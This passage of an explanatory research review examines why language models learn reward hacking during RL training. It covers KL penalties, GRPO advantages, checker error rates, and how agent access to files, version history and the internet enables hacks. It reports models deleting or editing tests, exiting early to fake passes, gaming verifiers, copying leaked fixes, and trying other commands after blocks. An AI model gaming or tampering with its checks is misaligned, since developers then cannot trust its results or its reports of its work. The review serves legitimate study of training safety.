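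Real training runs do not follow this formula closely. Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of its training problems at the start, yet hacks soon outnumbered its correct solutions. That average included problems it could hardly ever solve, and a trick reinforced on those problems also works on easier ones. The formula does not capture this because it treats each problem separately. It also describes where training would settle, not when it gets there, so it cannot explain why hacking began earlier or later in the runs by Deng and colleagues.

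### Why the stated β can mislead

The reward and β affect the best policy only through their ratio, so a reward of 4 with a β of 0.02 gives the same best policy as a reward of 1 with a β of 0.005.

GRPO changes this ratio during training because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. If one attempt in 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it makes the reward about four times as large relative to the penalty. A β of 0.02 then acts like one of about 0.005. This weakens the penalty when a hack first appears in a group of failures, which is when a developer would most want it to be strong. Holding hacks to 1% in the example would take a β of about 1.5, allowing for the rescaling and for the groups that contain no hack and so give no reward signal. When all 16 attempts pass, every advantage is zero and only the penalty acts on the policy.

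Refreshing the reference model weakens the penalty further, because the penalty then slows the policy's drift but hardly limits the total drift. Suppose a developer sets β at 0.41, trains until the policy settles, makes that policy the new reference and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of a hack by about 11, so a hack that makes up 1% of responses after one round makes up 10% after two, 56% after three and 93% after four. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps contained 26 rounds of 400 steps. If the policy had settled in every round, keeping such a hack at 1% to the end would have taken a β of almost 11.

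Resetting the reference model can still help in some settings. In RLHF experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues found that it led to better summaries and that the reward model was more accurate on the resulting policies.

Response length also matters, because the divergence adds up over every token. If training shifts a 5,000-token solution by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 50 nats, while the hack in the example requires only 7. A penalty on the whole response can therefore penalize a model more for learning to reason at length than for learning to cheat, which may be part of why developers of reasoning models found the penalty such a hindrance.

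### Training runs with the penalty on

The earliest careful test came from RLHF, where Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in runs whose policy and reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, was the same with or without a penalty. The 1.2-billion-parameter reward model gave higher scores with a penalty at the same distance, so the gap between measured and true quality was larger. In these runs, the penalty's only safety benefit was that it made training settle earlier.

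If that holds in general, this view is largely the same as the one about training length, since a weak penalty lets a policy move further from the original model. One difference is that a penalty against a fixed reference keeps working however long the run lasts, while early stopping depends on someone choosing the right moment. Gao and colleagues also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limited how far each update could move from a recent policy. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they could not say why.

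Evidence from coding tasks bears more directly on the blatant hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used open models to replicate an Anthropic study. The researchers trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were hard programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.

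All four models learned to hack at most of the KL penalty weights tested (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and later stopped. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found that models mentioned the hack less often in their written reasoning if trained with the penalty.

In another set of runs, Golechha and colleagues removed the descriptions of the loopholes from the prompt and instead taught the models about them beforehand by fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents. They set β to zero and trained each model twice. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. Removing the penalty therefore did not reliably produce hacking, just as a penalty of 0.02 did not reliably prevent it.

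Describing a loophole in the prompt, as these runs did, weakens the KL penalty for using it. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, and the description makes the reference model more likely to use the loophole too. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by using no prompt or fine-tuning that encouraged hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B with a KL penalty in three environments, covering code, medical chat and biographies, and hacking emerged in each.

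The formula predicts most of this. Golechha and colleagues had filtered out the problems that a much stronger model could solve in one try, so the model rarely passed without hacking, and all three of their β values are far below the level at which the KL penalty would cancel the gain from hacking. Their runs are good evidence that restoring InstructGPT's setting would not have prevented the hacks, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a β of 0.4.

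A toy experiment shows that a strong penalty can undo an improvement. *Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the share of wrong answers among accepted ones from about 13% to between 2% and 3%. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the network close to the original model's mixture of right and wrong answers.

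The network has about 100,000 parameters, so the numbers will not carry over to a language model. But by the same reasoning, the penalty would help when training makes the mixture worse, because it pulls the model back towards the original mixture. In the same experiments, a wrong answer that was accepted on every problem could spread well beyond its original share at a higher learning rate.

### Staying close without a penalty

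Removing the KL penalty also lets a policy move away from the original model less than one might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy fixed examples. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but diverged more from the original model and forgot much more.

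Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so it tends to shift probability among things the model already does. To test whether this explains why reinforcement learning diverges less from the original model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differed in whether they trained on the model's own responses and whether they learned from wrong answers. The smaller divergence came from training on the model's own responses, not from learning from wrong answers.

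They also proved that, for pass/fail rewards and under suitable conditions, training without any penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass. The penalised formula approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero. In theory, a run with a β of 0.001 and a run with no penalty therefore move towards the same policy.

Keeping a model close to the original does not protect against hacking on a task that the model cannot solve honestly. On such a task, the closest policy that always passes is one that always hacks, and in the example its KL divergence from the original model is only 7 nats. A model could keep its general knowledge, style and most of its habits, and still tamper with every test it could not pass honestly.

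The theorem assumes a family of policies with a convenient mathematical shape (mixing two members always gives another member), which a large neural network does not have. Ordinary gradient training also departs from it in a systematic way. For two accepted answers to the same problem, with probabilities π₁ and π₂, *Wrong the Same Way* gives the rate at which their ratio changes when nothing carries over between problems:

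d/dt log(π₁/π₂) ∝ (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

V is the share of responses that pass. The more common answer becomes more common relative to the rarer one, and this effect fades as V approaches 100%. If a problem has a fairly common honest solution, the effect favours that solution over a rare hack. If the hack is more common than the honest solution, the effect favours the hack, and a KL penalty could help by pulling the policy back towards the original proportions.

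### When the KL divergence measures the wrong thing

A policy can also go badly wrong while staying very close to the original model, if its reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the reward as true quality plus an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, while being no better than the original model.

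Such a policy produces a hugely overrated response on rare occasions. Suppose the reference model produces a response overrated by x with probability 1/x³. To raise its average reward by 10, a policy needs to produce such a response with probability 10/x. This requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.15 nats for x = 1,000 but only about 0.002 nats for x = 100,000, so the policy can exploit larger errors while staying closer to the reference model.

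A checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1 rules this out, and Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failure. If no response can score more than 1, a policy has to hack often to gain much, and frequent hacking measurably raises the KL divergence. The theorem therefore describes a danger that learned reward scores may pose but pass/fail checkers do not, so it cannot explain why hacking became more blatant after developers switched from learned scores to checkers.

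The results of Kwa and colleagues do cast doubt on the claim that the KL penalty kept RLHF under control. They prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy keeps improving as the penalty is loosened. They sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them roughly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained about 0.026 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. In practice, the errors probably do depend on quality, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

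Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept the idea of anchoring but changed how to measure distance. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. They proposed the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

Chi-squared divergence, averaged over the policy's own responses, is 1,110 for the hack that goes from 0.09% to 100% and 4 for an honest solution that goes from 20% to 100%. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract the square root of the divergence from the reward, which is 33 for the hack and 2 for the honest solution. KL divergence is 7.0 nats for the hack and 1.6 for the honest solution, so chi-squared separates the two much more sharply. A weight of 0.03 on the square root is enough to cancel the hack's reward of 1, and it subtracts 0.06 from the honest solution's reward.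 A KL penalty that cancels the hack's reward subtracts 0.23 from the honest solution's.

Under their theory, the weight should also equal the standard deviation of the measured reward multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between measured and true reward on the original model's responses. A more accurate checker therefore needs a smaller weight. High accuracy on ordinary responses does not guarantee safety, even though the formula seems to support the developers who dropped the penalty for programs they trusted. If the original model passes honestly 20% of the time and hacks 0.09% of the time, and the checker accepts both, the correlation is 0.997. The recommended weight is then about 0.03, which is still enough to cancel the hack's reward under the chi-squared penalty. A KL penalty with the same weight would cancel only about a fifth of it.

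Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Results with the chi-squared penalty also varied less across repeated runs, but nearly all of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

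Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a penalty on each action can miss a small change in behaviour that leads to a very different situation many steps later. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that differed only slightly in each dose let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, and training with the best KL penalty on actions did no better than the starting policy. A penalty on the situations the policy reached worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but the researchers expected them to differ once developers trained models with tools. For a coding agent, a single command that edits a test could be a small change that a penalty on actions misses.

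Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that steers training towards regions where the reward changes more gradually. They argue that exploits of a grader are often fragile, so that a slight change to a response makes the reward collapse. In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned grade-school mathematics with another language model as judge. As the model began to fool the judge, the training gradient grew sharply and the true reward collapsed. The new penalty prevented this, and it worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

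They do not show that the method avoids flat exploits. A command that ends the program before the tests run earns a full pass however the model writes the rest of its answer, so this exploit is probably fairly flat. The method may therefore suit language-model judges better than test suites.

### What much stronger anchoring could do

Developers lowered the weight on the KL penalty from a few hundredths to near zero. Under the formula, hacking is the best policy at both ends of that range when a task is hard and has a workable exploit, and the UK institute's runs are consistent with this. A defender of this view can answer that even the highest of these weights was too low, and that a penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to the original model would have prevented hacking.

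Research on training with human preferences gives this view decent support. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the tie to the reference model, on models of three sizes and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose as they loosened the tie, then fell as they loosened it further. The models with the loosest ties often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The drop from 16.37 to 9.16 in the unpenalised runs of Laidlaw and colleagues also supports this view.

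A stronger KL penalty also makes the model learn less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raised β step by step for a one-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries. Higher values kept the policy closer to the reference model but also restricted its exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached the highest quality at a moderate distance from the reference model. According to the paper, this is because a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Limiting that distance is a poor approach for a developer who wants a model to solve problems it could hardly ever solve before.

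No one has reported both the hack rate and the honest pass rate for a language model trained against an exploitable test suite with β at 0.4 or above. The claim that strong anchoring would have prevented the frontier hacks therefore rests on the formula and on experiments with learned reward models.

Anchoring the model at an earlier stage of training is not an obvious substitute for anchoring it during reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then trained each further with reinforcement learning against a group of three small reward models. They measured damage by how far the reward models' scores outpaced accuracy on mathematics problems, summed over the run. The most conservative copy had the most damage, at 145.8, compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the others.

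This is weak evidence, because three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The weight of the penalty in the later stage also depended on β, so two things changed at once. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to conservative training making a model's responses less varied, but the three copies had almost the same entropy, a measure of that variety, when the later stage began. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a cautious starting point is enough to make later reinforcement learning safe.

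## The view that automated checkers are the main cause because their errors repeat exactly

This view holds that automated checkers make errors that are unusually easy to learn from, because a trick that works once earns full reward every time. It is more specific than blaming grader errors in general. Even a long run with no KL penalty will not teach a policy to cheat if cheating earns nothing, but every reward hack exploits a grader error by definition, so the general claim explains very little.

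### Random and systematic errors

A checker's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The Youden index, which dates from 1950, combines the two:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If a checker accepts right and wrong responses equally often, J is 0, and if it accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, J is negative.

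Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on something else in the task or response, such as a keyword or the answer's format, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

If all errors are random, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference is J. GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so only differences in reward affect training. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, the averages are 0.9 and 0.2, and the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor. That factor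 changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Since every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often.

A systematic error gives the policy another way to raise its reward, but may barely lower J at first. In the experiment with the run_tests loophole, the model began by solving about 20% of the problems and hacking in 0.09% of its responses. If the checker made no other errors, its FPR was about 0.11% and its J was 0.999. If the policy then learned to hack whenever it would otherwise have failed, the FPR would rise to 100% and J would fall to zero, even though the checker had not changed.

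### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts on a hard task. Seven fail honestly and earn 0, and one hacks and earns 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The advantages are:

- the hack: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65
- each honest failure: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38

Now suppose all eight rollouts fail without hacking and the checker accepts one by chance. That rollout also gets an advantage of +2.65, so a single update looks the same. But each rollout was equally likely to be accepted, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each rollout's average advantage is zero. Over many groups, the updates from random acceptance therefore tend to cancel out. A hack that exploits a consistent gap in the checker gets +2.65 every time it appears alone among failures, so its updates accumulate.

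The pressure to hack weakens as more rollouts hack, but it doesn't reverse. If k of the eight rollouts hack and the rest fail, each hacking rollout has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). The advantage is 1.73 for two hacks, 1.00 for four and 0.38 for seven, and it reaches zero only when all eight rollouts hack.

### Noise and breadth of judgement

Unlike a test suite, a human reviewer gives scores that vary from one grading to the next and reads the whole response instead of looking only at test results. These two differences are easy to confuse.

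Variation in a grader's scores makes a hack slower to learn. If the grader catches the hack half the time and otherwise gives it full reward, all eight rewards are zero in half of the example's groups, and those groups cause no update. The hack's average advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.32. If the grader instead adds random variation to every score, with a standard deviation as large as the hack's one-point lead, the average advantage falls to roughly 0.9. Training still reinforces the hack in both cases.

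A reviewer who judges more broadly can reverse the update. Suppose the reviewer notices the tampering and gives it 0, but gives each of the seven honest failures 0.5 for a reasonable attempt. The hack's advantage is then −2.65 and each honest failure's is +0.38, so training makes the hack rarer.

Noise can also change the outcome if the model can solve the task. A trick that works half the time earns less than a correct answer that passes every time, so correct answers can overtake the trick as the model improves. On a task the model cannot solve, the trick spreads despite the noise because there are no correct answers to compete with it.

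Noise also explains less of the difference between automated checkers and RLHF than one might expect. Human raters disagree with each other, but a trained reward model is a fixed network that gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors are systematic too. If it is harder to fool with blatant tricks than a test suite, the main reason must be that its score reflects more of the response.

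### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors should affect GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines what happens to the wrong answers. They die out if J is above zero, take over if it is below zero, and keep their share if it is exactly zero.

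They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
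| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results clearly show the threshold at J = 0. Rad and colleagues also predict that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, and that checker errors only delay it. The runs were too short to test this, and the noisier ones were still behind when they ended. At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Even so, a checker that accepted 70% of wrong programs at random still made the model slightly better at programming. By contrast, the run_tests loophole initially let through only about 0.1% of wrong answers but later dominated the run.

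Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in Qwen3 8B on a set of basic Python problems. Their main experiment flipped the results of a whole group of rollouts at once. A flip reverses every advantage in the group, so flipping with probability p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, which is also the value of J. The clean run scored 0.890 on validation problems. Runs with up to 20% noise came within one point of that on average, and runs with 30% noise scored about two points lower. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping individual rollouts lowered scores more. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for the clean run.

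J doesn't account for every result with random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning and no collapse.

None of this work shows that a real checker with a 20% error rate is safe. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". In a separate run, they replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each test would pass. The true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores from this model kept rising.

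### Training with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues trained two open models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which they could check every answer exactly. They deliberately changed the checker so that it made one kind of error. Each main run had 500 steps of 256 rollouts. The table gives the share of correct answers on new problems after training. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% right.

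| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

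Randomly accepting half the wrong answers lowered scores by a few points, while accepting any answer that contained a particular word could destroy the skill. The two words had different effects because models learned different habits with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then did the arithmetic much as before. Once nearly every rollout contained the word and earned the reward, the advantages vanished and learning stalled. Models that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

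The most direct evidence against judging a checker by its error rate came from the approximate answers. The original checker accepted wrong answers within a range on both sides of the true value. The researchers kept only the half of that range above the true value, or only the half below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial FPR was lower, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas an error on both sides leaves the true value in the middle of the accepted range.

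A high error rate can also be fairly harmless. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its FNR started near 100%, which put J close to zero, yet the models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. That value of J reflected the models' first responses, and they soon stopped writing responses like those.

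Egashira and colleagues also tested this view's central claim, that exact repetition matters, by making the same triggers work only some of the time. When "python" earned the reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. The milder errors also did less damage as they became less reliable. So repetition matters, at least on a task that the models could learn to do honestly about nine times in ten. On problems beyond a model's ability, a trick that works half the time would still earn more reward than any alternative.

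### Changing only the checker

Arithmetic with planted keywords is very different from the tasks used to train frontier models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a flaw that a developer could easily leave in a checker by accident. They gave models descriptions of toy trains, said which ones travelled east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the same trains and compared the results with the labels the model had been given. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any general rule.

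To close this gap, the researchers then built a second checker that gives every train and car a new name before it applies the rule. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist.

They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps under identical settings, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the two scores stayed together throughout.

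This pair of runs is close to the test needed for each of the five explanations, because the starting model and the length of training were the same and only the checker differed. The Qwen3-4B models trained on the same LeetCode problems without the run_tests loophole provide similar evidence, since they hacked about 0% of the time. However, Helff and colleagues studied only one type of puzzle and one fairly small model, and listing names is a milder form of reward hacking than disabling a test.

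Their result is also a reason to revise the view. The stricter checker is also automated and would repeat any error as exactly as the original. It worked better because it tested something closer to what the task required. Exact repetition makes a gap easier to learn, but a checker that tests broadly enough leaves less to exploit.

The same shortcut appears in released models. On 1,000 of these puzzles, GPT-5-nano listed names 368 times, including on 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 did so only four times, though in one case it disguised the list as a rule with many alternatives. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the three Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the contrast to RLVR, though they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Training length also seems to matter, since OLMo-3 32B never took the shortcut and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, took it 13 times.

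### How common such gaps are

These experiments would have little relevance to frontier models if exploitable gaps were rare in real training tasks. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for such gaps in two sets of tasks that ask an agent to repair real software. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and needed only one attempt on 18.4%. For R2E-Gym, a set built for training, the overall figure was at least 25.0%.

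Rajan confirmed the SWE-bench exploits by running them against the reference solution. The R2E-Gym figure relies on a weaker check of the attacker's declared strategy. An attacker trying to break a test suite will also find gaps that a policy trying to fix the software might never find, so the audit measures the number of tasks where a policy could learn to hack, not the number where one did.

The gaps in the test suites are harder to close than to find. When a language model wrote new tests to repair the suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution, so the repair replaced false positives with false negatives.

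Other gaps come from how the checker runs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing checkers before training, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to see what they wrongly accept. Its examples include a checker that runs only the tests the model can see and one that treats printed output as proof that a program works.

Checkers for mathematics tend to err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based answer checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but rejected between 7% and 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. Some do accept wrong answers, such as a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the true value is 10,000 or more. Test suites for code mostly err by accepting too much. When one study expanded the tests of a popular coding benchmark 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 19%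 to 29%.

This difference in direction fits the larger rise in exploit rates that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found on coding tasks. A model cannot exploit a checker that wrongly rejects correct answers. It can learn to write its answers differently, as Qwen did when it switched to Chinese, but it still has to solve the problem.

### Why many gaps never become hacks

Models often train against flawed checkers without learning to exploit them, as Zhang (2026) found with naturally leaky tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. A full account has to explain how those flaws differ from the ones whose exploitation comes to dominate a run.

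Part of the answer is that the model has to produce responses that trigger the checker's error. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, it never wrote the word, and training went as well as with an error-free checker. In another experiment, the checker accepted any response within a certain length range. Models had difficulty producing responses of that length, and in most runs fewer than 30% of wrong answers earned a reward.

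To study starting frequency more closely, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one model to exploit each. They also calculated a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect checker. A negative value means that the phrase tends to appear in worse responses. Two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage but very different effects:

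- "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model ended up repeating its instructions, and accuracy fell to 2%.
- "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The phrase died out, and accuracy reached 89%.

The example with eight rollouts doesn't predict this, because both phrases earned full reward every time. This may happen because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a phrase can become rarer along with the style of answer it belongs to, even though the checker rewards it.

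Moya and colleagues give a more general condition. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more probable. In their simplified model of training, the hacked share q of accepted responses grows exactly when:

q‖s_H − s_G‖² + (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) > 0

The first term reflects the reward from hacks, and it grows as hacks become more common. The second reflects how learning to be correct affects hacking, and it is negative if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour them over hacks. In that case a rare hack becomes rarer, but once a hack is common enough, the reward it earns can make it more common still. That would fit the two phrases, though the directions change during training, so nobody can determine a fixed threshold in advance.

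However, starting frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the run_tests hack started at 0.09%, far below "let me verify", and still took over. The arithmetic models soon learned to earn almost every reward honestly, whereas Qwen3-4B remained unable to solve many of the LeetCode problems, and the run_tests hack worked on all of them.

*Wrong the Same Way* isolates the effect of an exploit that works on every problem by varying how many problems in its toy multiplication task accepted the same wrong answer. Under GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem accepted its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems accepted the same one.

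This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Accepting a certain wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The pattern disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one problem could not affect another.

In this small setting, the researchers gave a checker both kinds of gap, then compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted errors. Accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared wrong answer than after removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a faster learning rate. Counting errors would not have distinguished the two repairs. However, some effects reversed direction when the learning rate changed.

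Still, the distinction matches what OpenAI saw in its coding run. The two hacks that spread through that run worked on any task, while a test suite that omits one unusual input can be exploited only on its own problem. By this reasoning, unrelated gaps in a quarter of the tasks could be less dangerous than one flaw in the software that runs all the tests.

The view fits less well with hacks in which a model rewrites its own tests. The tests may have been accurate until the model edited them, in which case the model created the false positive rather than finding it. Gupta and Joshi accordingly list flaws in the checker separately from access that lets a model alter it. More thorough tests would have closed the gap in the train puzzles, but they would not prevent hacking by a model that can delete them.

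## The view that access to files and tools is the main cause

A chatbot can only return text, while a coding agent can also run shell commands, read and change files, and in some setups use the internet. Many of the best-known hacks, such as deleting a test, are impossible without this access. On this view, older models flattered users and padded their answers because they could only produce text, and newer models began to tamper with tests once developers gave them access to those tests.

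Access also gives a policy more chances to find a hack by accident. Suppose that at each step an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening a file that gives away the answer. The chance that it opens one at least once is about 5% in an attempt of 50 steps and about 12% in one of 130. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training run in which the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130, so these lengths are realistic. Real steps are not independent, but longer attempts should still make rare hacks easier to find.

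### Gaming, tampering and finding the answer

An agent games a checker when it exploits a gap in what the checker measures without changing the checker. It tampers when it changes the checker or something the checker relies on, such as the clock that times a program. It can also find the answer and copy it, in which case the checker works properly and the solution may be correct, but the agent has not solved the problem.

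Each kind of access opens different routes:

| What the model can do | Routes this opens |
|---|---|
| Write text that a person or another model reads | Gaming: flattery, padding, false confidence |
| Write code that the grader runs | Gaming: returning the exact values the tests expect. Tampering: replacing a test function |
| Read files | Gaming: fitting the code to visible tests. Finding the answer: copying a fix left in the project |
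| Change files and run commands | Tampering: editing tests, scoring code or timers |
| Use the internet | Finding the answer: looking up a published fix. Tampering: attacking the systems that run the evaluation |

Some hacks fall between these categories. For example, a program that exits early and signals success exploits how the checker reads results, but it also prevents the checker from testing the program properly.

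More thorough tests make gaming harder, but to stop tampering and copying, a developer has to put the tests out of the model's reach and remove the solutions. The access view is therefore strongest as an explanation of these two behaviors. It also fits the finding that reasoning training raised exploit rates more on coding tasks than on others, although the checker view fits that finding equally well.

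### Training runs with the answers left in reach

Software tasks for agents usually come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The agent gets the project as it stood before the fix, but its copy may still contain the fix, for example in the version history, which records every change to the code.

*Maco-RL* reports that models copied such leftovers during training as well as in benchmark tests. The models used the version history, old build folders and a second copy of the source code in a neighbouring folder. The developers removed all of these and restored the original test files before scoring, so an agent's edits to the tests could not affect its reward.

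The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes the same leak in the packaged copies of projects that come with SWE-bench. When Xiaomi trained Qwen3-32B on uncorrected copies, the model tended to earn rewards by looking at changes made after the bug was reported. Xiaomi tracked this by counting certain commands, including one that lists a project's whole history, but the count is only a rough guide because engineers also use that command for legitimate reasons.

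The Qwen team removed the later changes from the version history before training Qwen3-Coder-Next, but agents learned to fetch them from the code-hosting site GitHub instead. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so rather than cut off access, the team blocked any command that combined a link to the project's page with a download tool. When the team inspected attempts by hand, the hacks had effectively disappeared. Rogero adds that agents had responded to earlier blocks by trying other commands.

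The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares a run with this block to a run without it, which is close to the experiment needed to test whether access is the main cause. But the comparison tracks benchmark scores during training, and these scores do not distinguish a copied fix from an original one. It shows that agents learn to fetch answers when doing so is rewarded, but not how each trained model would behave in the other's environment.

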